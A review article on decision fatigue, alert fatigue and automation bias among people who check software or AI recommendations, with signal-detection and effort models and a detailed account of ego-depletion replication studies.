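# Decision fatigue and alert fatigue in professionals who review automated recommendations

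## What reviewing automated recommendations involves and how scrutiny is measured

Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that people put less effort into decisions, or make worse ones, after making many in a row. Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to warnings, which researchers attribute to too many warnings or too many uninformative ones. Both ideas are relevant to professionals who approve, change or reject recommendations made by software, often many times in a shift.

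Institutions rely on these reviewers to stop the software's mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems and expects overseers to be able to disregard or reverse a system's output. If reviewers check less carefully as hours, decisions or alerts accumulate, the safeguard weakens during the shift, though the record of approvals may still look normal. Researchers have looked for such a decline among judges, nurses, radiologists and laboratory volunteers, and they disagree about how large it is and whether decision fatigue exists at all.

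### Three cases

A doctor orders a drug in a hospital's electronic record. Clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians warnings or recommendations about a particular patient) compares the drug with the patient's other medicines and interrupts to warn that two of them may interact. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning, which is called an override. An override is appropriate if the warning was wrong or irrelevant for this patient, but overriding a correct warning could lead to an adverse drug event. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, also count it as an override when the clinician clicks "acknowledge" and then does not do what the alert called for. A count of overrides can therefore include both warnings that clinicians considered and rejected and warnings they clicked through by reflex.

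A radiologist looking for a tumour on a CT scan has to decide under uncertainty, and Heeger's lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, use this example to introduce the subject. When an AI system has marked a suspicious region on the scan, the radiologist also has to decide whether the mark is right. They still have to check the rest of the image, because the system may have missed a tumour.

When a programmer asks an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out work in several steps) to repair a fault, the agent stops to ask permission for particular actions and later presents a finished change. According to a position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, users end up approving one request after another and stop paying close attention, which some writers call "approval fatigue". Experienced developers also take shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what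 it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts). The paper draws on other people's studies and developers' own accounts. It is good evidence that the worry is widespread among people who do this work, but weaker evidence that their checking declines over a shift.

### Six overlapping terms

Several research traditions have named something that could go wrong in these cases. The names overlap, and writers do not always keep them apart.

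| Term | Meaning | What has to accumulate first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | The hypothesis that making many decisions in a row leads to less effortful or worse decisions | Decisions |
| Alert fatigue | A decline in appropriate responses to warnings | Warnings, especially uninformative ones |
| Time-on-task effect | Any change in performance with time spent continuously on a task, whatever its cause | Time at work |
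| Vigilance decrement | A fall in the detection of rare signals during a period of continuous monitoring | Time spent watching |
| Automation complacency | Reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right | Experience of a reliable system |
| Automation bias | Following an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for evidence | Nothing; it can happen on the first case |

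The time-on-task effect is the broadest of these. It covers any change in performance with time spent working, whatever the cause, including improvement through practice. Decision fatigue refers more narrowly to a decline caused by making decisions. If two reviewers have each worked three hours on equally hard cases, but one has decided 20 and the other 200, decision fatigue predicts a difference in their performance. In most workplaces, the number of decisions rises with the hours worked, so records of ordinary shifts seldom separate the two effects.

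Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, treat decision fatigue as a special case of mental fatigue in which tired people prefer easy options and simple rules. They criticise other researchers for using the term loosely. Few studies state in advance which change in behaviour would count as fatigue, and almost any change is easy to explain as fatigue afterwards. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* (2026), for example, reports that people commonly use the term for "changes" in performance over repeated decisions, which taken literally would include improvement.

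Vigilance decrement occurs when people watch for rare signals. They may go an hour without making an important decision, so the number of decisions is unlikely to explain why they miss signals.

Alert fatigue can last beyond a single shift. A rested doctor may dismiss a warning at once, having learned over months that it is usually irrelevant. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences on how clinicians respond. They describe the proposal as hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it, but it would improve on existing practice. They searched systematic reviews of alerts aimed at physicians and found 22 that reported a relevant figure, but only one that said how it measured alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts, which is a suspected cause of alert fatigue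 and doesn't measure how clinicians responded.

Automation complacency and automation bias are the hardest pair to separate. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, lists three common elements of complacency: a person monitors an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance fails as a result. This definition depends on how often the person checks. The usual source for automation bias is Mosier and colleagues, whose definition appears in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring. They define it as using the automated cue in place of one's own search for information. This leads to omission errors, where the person misses a problem because the system gave no warning of it, and commission errors, where the person follows wrong advice.

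A radiologist who glances only at the marked regions may be showing both automation bias and complacency, and the questionnaire paper also lists omission and commission errors under complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) observed that researchers had usually studied the two separately, and proposed a single model of attention for both. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* also lists the end of a shift among the times when people are least likely to catch a system's errors, so complacency could be one source of a time-on-task effect.

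### The default action

The default action is the response that lets the reviewer carry on with the least effort, which for a recommendation is usually acceptance. If a programmer approves an agent's recommendation, the agent continues, but rejecting it means finding out what is wrong and deciding what to do instead. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, similarly says that taking a system's output at face value is often the easiest option for clinicians.

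The easiest response to an alert is to override it, not accept it, because the doctor wants to place the order and can dismiss the warning with one click. The same loss of scrutiny will therefore raise the acceptance rate for recommendations and the override rate for alerts. If a hospital pooled the two when measuring how often its staff agree with the computer, these changes could cancel out.

Accepting an AI's finding is easier for a radiologist if it goes into the draft report unless the radiologist deletes it, but dismissing it is easier if each mark requires the radiologist to look again and justify a further test. When the AI marks nothing, the default is to agree that the image is normal and move on. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

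Researchers have to identify the default for each job before they look at the data, or they run into the problem that Andersson and colleagues describe. In their own study of nurses who assess patients by telephone, they predicted beforehand that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because a high rating is the safe way to avoid the further questions needed to rule out a serious condition. They also predicted that each nurse would fall back more often on a "personal default", the rating that nurse gives most often. A personal default is an individual habit, unlike the default action, which depends on how the task and the screen are set up.

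A default response does not prove that the reviewer failed to think. Most recommendations from a good system should be accepted, and a clinician may have good reasons for dismissing a warning.

### Catch rate, false rejections, sensitivity and criterion

Software can log each response and how long it took, and sometimes which supporting documents the reviewer opened. These records don't show whether the reviewer took in the evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people followed wrong advice after they had accessed enough information to recognise it as wrong. Researchers therefore check responses against a set of recommendations that someone has independently established as right or wrong.

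Two proportions then describe the reviewer's performance:

- catch rate, H = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations
- false rejection rate, F = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for studying decisions made on uncertain evidence, combines them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects whatever looks more suspicious than some threshold. In the notation of Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*:

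- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average wrong recommendation and the average right one, as they appear to the reviewer. At a d′ of 0, the reviewer cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A reviewer with a high c needs strong evidence of error before rejecting a recommendation, and so accepts more of them.

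Published values of c need careful interpretation because authors count different responses as hits. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit, so a negative bias there means a readiness to accept advice, whereas with the formulas above it means a readiness to reject it.

The same formulas apply to alerts if a "wrong recommendation" means an alert that did not deserve a response. Suppose that 90 of 100 alerts are irrelevant and a clinician dismisses all 100. The catch rate is 100%, and the clinician has responded correctly to 90 alerts. All the harm lies in the false rejections, which are the 10 alerts that mattered.

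### A worked example

Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations in each part of a shift, and 10 of each 100 are wrong. Early in the shift, two reviewers each reject 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 5 of the 90 right ones. Late in the shift, their results differ.

| | Both, early | Reviewer A, late | Reviewer B, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | 8 | 6 | 5 |
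| Right recommendations rejected (of 90) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Acceptance rate | 87% | 93% | 90% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 93 | 95 | 90 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Criterion, c | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Reviewer A still distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones as well as before, and now only demands more evidence before rejecting one. Reviewer B has lost some of that ability and lets through 5 errors, compared with A's 4, but a manager who saw only the acceptance rates would worry more about A.

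B's criterion, c, rises from 0.4 to 0.8 although B rejects exactly as many right recommendations as before. It rises because the wrong recommendations now look less suspicious to B, which shifts the midpoint from which c is measured. B's threshold has stayed the same relative to the right recommendations. A rise in c alone therefore does not prove that a reviewer has become more willing to accept recommendations, and c has to be read together with F.

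Whether A's change is a decline in quality depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Late in the shift, A makes more correct decisions (95, up from 93) and wrongly rejects fewer sound recommendations (1, down from 5), but misses more errors (4, up from 2). The late pattern is better if a missed error does less than twice the harm of a false rejection, and worse if it does more. B's late pattern is worse than the early one however the two kinds of mistake are weighted. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the general rule that the best criterion depends on how common the signals are, on sensitivity, and on how harmful or beneficial each outcome is. A reviewer who learns during a shift that the system is rarely wrong may have good reason to demand more evidence before rejecting.

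The share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for the two measures. *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia article (Wixted, 2026), compares two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test. Both have a d′ of 2.0, but the lower scorer is much more willing to say "yes". *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of words, with or without AI recommendations. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. The participants were lay people doing 20 word puzzles, so the result supports the method of measurement more than any claim about professionals.

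Frequent rejection is not a reliable sign of good reviewing either. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models, rather than people, reviewed another system's recommendations, with varying amounts of detail about how that system had reached them. The models caught nearly every planted error regardless of the amount of detail. But the most susceptible model rejected 96% of the correct recommendations when given the most detailed accounts, up from 58% when given none.

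Quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this usually happens because the inspectors' criterion changes, meaning how much evidence they need before they call an item faulty. Remedies designed for a changed criterion would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity, which is the ability to tell faulty items from good ones.

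The formula for d′ gives a value independent of the criterion only if the reviewer's impressions of right and wrong recommendations both follow normal curves with equal spread, and simple accept-or-reject data are not enough to test this. Small samples are a more practical problem. With 10 wrong recommendations, the difference between catching 8 and catching 6 could easily be chance, and a reviewer who catches all 10 has no calculable z(H). A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases in each group, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. Comparing the early and late parts of a shift with any confidence requires data from many shifts or many reviewers.

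The acceptance rate can also change when the reviewer's performance does not. If only 5 of the 100 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer with the early-shift catch rate and false rejection rate will accept about 91% of the recommendations, up from 87%. This rise is larger than the one that accompanied B's real loss of sensitivity. A change in the acceptance or override rate therefore does not by itself show a decline in quality, yet much of the medical literature reports only these rates. Of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, 10 reported override rates and 10 reported acceptance rates, but only 3 reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

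## Theories of why scrutiny might fall with time on task

A reviewer who catches fewer errors late in a shift may have become less able to check carefully, or may still be able to but no longer think it worth the effort. Psychologists and economists have proposed explanations of both kinds. According to the strength model of self-control and some theories of vigilance, work uses up a limited mental capacity. According to theories of effort and of information acquisition, people weigh the benefit of checking against the time and effort it takes, and check less when the benefit falls or the effort rises.

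### The strength model

*The Strength Model of Self-Control* (Baumeister, Vohs and Tice, 2007) compares self-control to a muscle that tires with use. It defines self-control as the capacity to alter one's own responses, especially to bring them into line with rules, ideals or long-term goals. A programmer who feels like clicking "approve" but reads the code instead is exercising self-control. According to the model, each such act draws on a limited store of energy and leaves less for the next one, even if the next task is quite different. This reduced state is called ego depletion. The paper also proposes that blood glucose is an important part of the energy, which would make the store physical.

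The model bears on decision fatigue because it was extended from self-control to choice. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) traces the idea of decision fatigue back to ego depletion. The extended model holds that effortful decisions use the same energy as self-control, and that active responses use more of it than passive ones. On this account, every decision a reviewer makes uses some of that energy, and rejecting a recommendation uses more than letting it through. Depletion should also harm reasoning more than rote memory, because reasoning needs deliberate control. A depleted doctor should still recognise a familiar drug name, but have more trouble working out whether the dose suits a patient with failing kidneys.

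Psychologists usually test the model with two tasks in a row. Some volunteers begin with a task that requires self-control, and others begin with a similar task that does not. Everyone then does an unrelated second task that requires self-control. The model predicts that the first group will do worse on the second task. If self-control were instead a mental programme that the first task switched on, the first group should do better. Choudhury and Saravanan acknowledge that several preregistered tests, in which researchers committed to a method beforehand, have failed to reproduce the effect.

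Athletes hold back before their muscles give out, and Baumeister and colleagues think that people do the same with self-control, which makes the model harder to test. They report that cash incentives can restore the performance of depleted volunteers, which would be hard to explain if the store were empty. They also report that people cut back more when they expect to need self-control later. If two reviewers have done the same work, the one with more hours left should therefore check less carefully, and scrutiny might even recover towards the end of a shift. A reviewer who makes a special effort late in the day should then do markedly worse on any unexpected demanding task that follows.

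### Effort as a cost

Other theories do not assume such a store. In *The expected value of control*, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) start from the observation that people avoid mental effort, and will put off a goal or give up some reward to escape a demanding task. Their theory concerns cognitive control, the mechanisms that let people pursue a goal despite distraction or habit. Their main example is the Stroop task, in which people see the word "green" printed in red and have to name the colour of the print. This takes control because people read the word automatically.

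The theory treats the use of control as a decision, in which people choose what to concentrate on and how hard. Together these two choices make up a "signal", whose expected value is

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The state covers the surroundings and the person's own condition, including motivation. For each possible outcome, such as catching an error or missing it, the formula multiplies the outcome's value by its probability at that level of effort. It adds up the results and subtracts a penalty that grows with the intensity of the effort. The person picks the signal with the highest total. More effort usually improves accuracy, but past some point the improvement is worth less than the extra effort, so the best level is normally below the maximum.

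If the theory is right, people should work harder when success is better rewarded and when their effort has more influence on whether they get the reward. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested both predictions in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* and found that participants invested more control in each case. This is good evidence that people adjust their effort to what it brings them, but it doesn't show why they would reduce it over several hours.

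The formula alone does not explain why scrutiny would fall with time on task. Its cost term depends only on the signal, so it is the same for an identical check in the eighth hour as in the first. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, propose that the mental processes used for demanding work can serve only a few tasks at once, and that the feeling of effort reflects the value of their best alternative use. *Feeling the force*, a study of a simulated workday, applies this model to long sessions. Daydreaming is always available and immediately rewarding, so if the reward for the task is fixed, continuing becomes steadily less worthwhile by comparison. Scrutiny should then fall faster when reviewers have something more attractive to do. If it fell at the same rate whatever the alternatives, that would count against the opportunity-cost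 theory.

### When a check is worth making

A simple case shows how this weighing works for someone reviewing recommendations. A check is worth making if

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > effort cost of the check

Suppose that 2 in 100 recommendations are wrong, that a careful check finds 70% of the errors, and that catching one avoids a loss of 100 units. The average gain from a check is 0.02 × 0.7 × 100 = 1.4 units. If the reviewer considers the effort of checking equivalent to losing 1 unit, the check is worth making. A large enough change in the error rate, the detection rate, the size of the loss or the effort can reverse this.

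| Situation | Chance of error | Chance the check finds it | Loss avoided | Gain | Effort cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 0.02 | 0.7 | 100 | 1.4 | 1 | Yes |
| The reviewer is tired | 0.02 | 0.7 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.5 | No |
| The reviewer believes the software errs half as often | 0.01 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.7 | 1 | No |
| The reviewer's checks have become less effective | 0.02 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.8 | 1 | No |
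| A colleague will catch half of any missed errors | 0.02 | 0.7 | 50 | 0.7 | 1 | No |

A reviewer may stop checking recommendations because checking has become more tiring or because they have learned to trust the software. Their acceptance rate rises by the same amount in either case, so researchers could not distinguish fatigue from learning using a log of decisions.

A rest might show whether scrutiny fell because of fatigue or because the reviewer's belief about the software changed. It should reduce the effort of checking without changing that belief, so if scrutiny returns after lunch, fatigue is the more likely explanation. News of a serious error is a poorer test because it could restore checking in both reviewers. If it leads the tired reviewer to believe that 3% of recommendations are wrong, the gain from a check rises to 2.1, which exceeds even the higher effort of 1.5.

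The trusting reviewer is right to stop checking if the real error rate has fallen to 1%, because a check takes 1 unit of effort and gains only 0.7. If the rate is still 2%, stopping loses a net 0.4 units per recommendation. A patient, who bears the loss from an error but not the effort of checking, would want the check in either case.

Reviewers may also stop checking because their early checks happen to find no errors. Suppose a reviewer initially considers software error rates of 1% and 3% equally likely, so the expected rate is 2%. Each check that finds nothing makes the lower rate more plausible. After 92 such checks in a row, the expected rate drops below 1.43%, and the expected benefit of a check falls below the 1 unit needed to justify it. Even if the true rate is 3%, about one reviewer in seven would find nothing in the first 92 checks, because errors are rare and checks miss some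 of them. A reviewer who has stopped checking won't discover that the estimate is too low unless someone else reports the harm.

### Rational inattention

The example treats checking as all or nothing, but reviewers can also look more or less closely. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, covers this choice. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, describe a person who has to pick one of several actions without knowing exactly how good each one is. The person first decides how much to find out and about what, and then takes the action that looks best. Finding out lowers the person's net payoff by λ (lambda) multiplied by the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy, the standard measure in information theory. The person can learn everything that matters when λ is zero, but at a higher λ some uncertainty is not worth removing.

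Matějka and McKay prove that someone who makes this trade-off as well as possible will choose action i with probability

P(i) = e^((vᵢ + αᵢ)/λ) ÷ Σⱼ e^((vⱼ + αⱼ)/λ)

This is a version of the logit rule, a common model of choice in economics. Here vᵢ is how good the action really is in the present case, and αᵢ is a weight that reflects how good it seemed before the person looked. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) expresses the weight through the logarithm of how often the person chooses the action overall. A reviewer who accepts 90% of recommendations therefore begins each new case leaning towards acceptance. When λ is small, even modest differences in v determine the choice. As λ rises, the choice depends less on v and more on the initial leaning.

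To see the size of the effect, suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong, that the reviewer knows this, and that every correct decision is worth 1 unit and every incorrect one nothing. Solving the model for four values of λ gives these results:

| Cost of information, λ | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.1% | 91% |
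| 0.3 | 68% | 0.3% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 26% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When λ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the acceptance rate goes up by only about two percentage points, while the catch rate falls by more than a quarter. When λ is above about 0.46, the reviewer no longer considers rejecting anything and so accepts everything without looking. If missed errors did more harm than false rejections, the reviewer would keep looking until λ reached a higher value.

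Sensitivity (d′) also falls, from about 4.7 at a λ of 0.2 to 2.2 at a λ of 0.4. The reviewer's ability is unchanged, but they gather less evidence, so right and wrong recommendations look more alike to them. A fall in measured sensitivity therefore does not prove that a reviewer's capacity has declined.

Learning can have the same effect as fatigue in this model too. If λ stays at 0.3 but the reviewer comes to believe that only 3% of recommendations are wrong, they accept everything, just as a reviewer with a much higher λ would.

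The logit rule does not include time. In their study of Swedish telephone nurses, Andersson and colleagues added fatigue by assuming that tiredness increases the effort needed to obtain and process information. From this, they predicted that tired nurses would fall back on personal defaults. The assumption would not explain tired reviewers making more mistakes of every kind, including many more rejections of sound recommendations. The theory also does not clearly predict whether tired nurses would work faster or slower. They might end calls sooner because they ask fewer questions, or later because they take longer to absorb each answer.

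### Exhaustion or boredom in long watches

A reviewer of a good system's output may see dozens of sound recommendations before a wrong one, and the work begins to resemble watching for a rare signal. In such work, people respond more slowly and miss more signals as time passes. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and two groups of theories explain it in opposite ways.

Overload theories hold that watching is hard work that draws on a limited supply of attention, and that a continuous task gives this supply no time to recover. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* calls this depletion the predominant explanation. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites supporting experiments in which performance declined more when volunteers had to hold both spatial and verbal information in mind than when they had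 to hold only one.

Underload theories hold that watching is so easy and monotonous that people get bored and begin to respond mechanically. In some versions, their attention also moves to their own thoughts. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reviews evidence for this view. Volunteers have done worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks to do, and they have reported more wandering thoughts as a session continued.

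One objection to boredom theories is that they don't explain why people find long watches tiring and stressful. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* accepts this objection to older theories, which blamed the decline on low arousal, but not to newer ones about mindlessness and mind-wandering. Keeping one's mind on something dull can take effort.

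If the task becomes more demanding, scrutiny should fall faster according to the overload theories and more slowly according to the underload theories. The experiments do not settle which is right, partly because there are different ways to make a task more demanding. Asking reviewers to remember more details adds to their memory load, whereas giving them more varied cases may mainly relieve boredom. Overload could explain the decline in some jobs, or in some hours of a job, and underload could explain it in others.

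### Capacity and willingness

The strength model and the overload theories depend on a capacity that runs down, while expected value of control, opportunity-cost theory and rational inattention require only that people become less willing to make an effort. Depletion could still be one reason for that change, since *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists energy among the costs of effort that theorists have proposed. The boredom theories don't require a depleted capacity either, but "willingness" fits them less well because people seldom decide to let their minds wander.

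Offering tired reviewers a bonus cannot by itself show whether scrutiny falls because they lose the capacity to check carefully or the motivation to do so. If they check carefully again, they must still have had the capacity. But the strength model also predicts this result, in the version where people conserve what is left of a limited resource. To separate the theories, researchers would have to test whether the extra effort made the same reviewers do worse on the next task. A bonus that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because it may have been too small.

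Baumeister and colleagues deny that their volunteers were merely unwilling to do more. They cite a finding that depleted people tolerate more boredom on a second task than other people do, which would be unlikely if they felt they had done enough. But depleted people may sit through something boring because that is the passive response, which the model predicts they will favour.

According to *Feeling the force*, the opportunity-cost model explains fatigue from mental effort, but not fatigue from sleep deprivation, as a matter of motivation. A radiologist at the end of a night shift may have both. Evidence that night staff miss more errors could therefore reflect a real loss of capacity from lack of sleep, without supporting the idea that making decisions used it up.

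## Ego-depletion experiments and their replications

According to the strength model, self-control runs down with use, so psychologists should be able to produce this ego depletion in a laboratory in under an hour. Early experiments seemed to do this easily. Groups of laboratories later ran much larger tests and found an effect close to zero, although a recent set of experiments with a longer first task found a moderate effect.

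### The original experiments

In *Ego depletion* (1998), Roy Baumeister and three colleagues reported four experiments. In the best known, volunteers had to eat radishes and resist chocolates. They then gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who had not had to resist the chocolates.

Most later experiments use the same two-task design. Researchers randomly assign participants to a demanding or an easier version of the first task, then compare the two groups' average scores on the second. They usually also ask participants how difficult or tiring the first task was, to confirm that the versions differed as intended. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference in scores must come from the first task. However, it may reflect boredom, annoyance or less willingness to help rather than lost energy.

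Two of the other 1998 experiments are closer to a reviewer's work. In one, people who had made a personally meaningful choice also gave up sooner on a later task, which suggested that choosing uses the same energy as resisting temptation. In the other, a task requiring a lot of self-control made people more passive afterwards. A reviewer in that state would presumably accept more recommendations by default. However, the choice experiment tested the effect of one significant choice rather than the many routine ones a reviewer makes.

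### The 2010 meta-analysis and the meaning of d

*Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), a meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues, combined the results of 198 tests of ego depletion from 83 studies into one estimate. The combined effect was d = 0.62, which psychologists consider medium-sized.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from one another. (The sensitivity measure d′ is a different statistic.) Suppose rested reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 between reviewers. The table shows what different values of d would mean for depleted reviewers.

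| d | Errors caught by depleted reviewers, on average | Chance that a random depleted reviewer does worse than a random rested one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 79 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 77 | 58% |
| 0.62 | 74 | 67% |

An effect of 0.1 would be too small to notice by watching a single reviewer, and it is also hard to detect in an experiment. Researchers need a little over 80 volunteers for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.62, but about 3,100 for an effect of 0.1.

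### How publication bias inflates an average

Suppose ego depletion does not exist, but many teams test for it with 20 volunteers in each group. Their results will vary by chance, and a difference will be statistically significant only if Cohen's d is at least about 0.64. If journals publish only the significant results that support the theory, every published study will report a large effect, and so will any meta-analysis of them. With 200 volunteers in each group, a d of about 0.2 is enough for significance. Selective publication therefore leaves a recognisable pattern in which smaller studies report larger effects.

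Carter and McCullough failed to produce the depletion effect in their own laboratory, then checked the data from the 2010 meta-analysis for publication bias. They reported in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control* (2014) that 151 of the 198 tests had given significant results, when only about 110 to 125 should have, given how small the studies were.

Carter and McCullough then tried to correct the estimate. Trim and fill, a method that adds studies that seem to be missing, added 73 and reduced d to 0.48. They also fitted a line relating the results to their precision and extended it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. This gave −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of −0.23 to 0.02. A variant designed for cases where a real effect exists gave 0.25, but researchers usually rely on it only if the basic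 version finds an effect distinguishable from zero, which it did not. Carter and McCullough therefore concluded that the data did not show any effect.

The estimates range from −0.10 to 0.48, so the conclusion depends heavily on the method. Carter and McCullough defend their line-drawing method with a case in which the complete record is known. The US drug regulator held results from 74 antidepressant trials, only some of which had appeared in journals. The published trials alone gave an effect of 0.41, which the method reduced to 0.29, close to the 0.31 from all the trials. The method is less reliable when studies differ widely in what they measure, and small studies can report larger effects for reasons other than publication bias.

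Eight of the 198 tests used a second task that required people to make active choices, which makes them the most relevant to decision fatigue. They had larger samples than the others, about 160 people on average, and the smallest combined effect, at 0.24. Only three were significant. The corrected estimate was 0.06, though eight tests are too few to make the correction reliable.

### Three multi-laboratory tests

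New experiments could avoid the problem if researchers fixed their methods in advance and published whatever they found. Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016) found no effect in one such test, reported in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*. Three larger projects spread the work over many laboratories.

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. Hagger had led the favourable meta-analysis six years earlier. The volunteers did two computer tasks from a study by Chandra Sripada and colleagues, which had found an effect of 0.69. The replication found an effect of d = 0.04, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.15. According to Discover Magazine, 22 of the 23 laboratories had predicted at least a small effect. Two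 found a significant effect in the predicted direction, and a third found one in the opposite direction.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), Junhua Dang and colleagues had volunteers do the Stroop task, naming the colours in which words were printed, and then an antisaccade task, which requires people to look away from a signal that naturally draws the eye. Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, the effect was small but statistically significant, at d = 0.10. It rose to 0.16 when the researchers left out people who might have been responding at random.

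The largest test came from researchers who included developers of the theory. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, recruited 3,531 people at 36 laboratories, each of which used one of two procedures:

- **Crossing out letters, then tracing figures.** Everyone spent seven minutes crossing out each letter "e" on a page, which built up a habit. On a new page, the easy group continued in the same way for eight minutes, while the other group had to check for nearby vowels before crossing out an "e". Everyone then tried to trace figures without lifting the pen or going over a line twice. Two of the three figures were impossible, and people could ring a bell to stop.
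- **Writing a story, then estimating.** People wrote about a recent trip for five minutes. The demanding version banned words containing the letters "a" or "n". Everyone then answered questions that call for careful guessing, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

The overall effect was d = 0.06, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.14. In the tracing task, people in the demanding condition gave up about 27 seconds sooner, after working for nearly 17 minutes. This difference was statistically significant (d = 0.15), but the number of attempts barely differed. The estimation questions, the closest of these measures to professional judgement, showed almost no effect (d = 0.01).

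Vohs and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They compared no effect with an effect of around 0.3, a rough midpoint between the 2010 meta-analysis and the 2016 replication. The data were 4.4 times more probable if there was no effect. This is moderate evidence against an effect of about 0.3, but it does not rule out a much smaller one. If some effect exists, their best estimate of its size was 0.08.

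Vohs and colleagues had also fixed their exclusion rules in advance, and these removed 30% of the sample, far more than the researchers expected. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant, with a size of 0.08, but the Bayesian analysis favoured neither hypothesis. Vohs and colleagues treat the full-sample analysis as exploratory because they decided to run it after seeing how many people the rules had excluded.

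In another exploratory analysis, the depletion effect was larger among people who said the first task had tired them more. This fits the idea that depletion requires real fatigue. But the volunteers gave these ratings after finishing the second task, and those who had struggled with it may have remembered the first one as more tiring. Effort, frustration, motivation and beliefs about willpower made no significant difference to the effect.

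Vohs and colleagues say the effect may not exist, may be real but small, or may be of still unknown reliability. The average effect across the three projects, weighted by the number of people analysed, is roughly 0.06. In the example of the planted errors, an effect of that size would reduce the number caught from 80 to a little over 79.

### Objections to the tasks

Baumeister and Vohs responded to the 2016 result by criticising the tasks as "new, mostly untested", in a reply quoted by Discover Magazine. Baumeister had suggested established tasks, but the project needed computer tasks that did not depend on language or culture. He then forwarded Sripada's study because it met those requirements, though he did not consider it a definitive test. *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay by a supporter of the theory, says that the replicators used a stripped-down version of the original procedure.

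Sripada and colleagues pointed to differences in the volunteers. Their own volunteers came to a psychiatric clinic, received $20, took a capsule of either Ritalin or a placebo, and waited an hour for it to work. Most of the volunteers in the 2016 study were unpaid students, who may have cared less about doing well.

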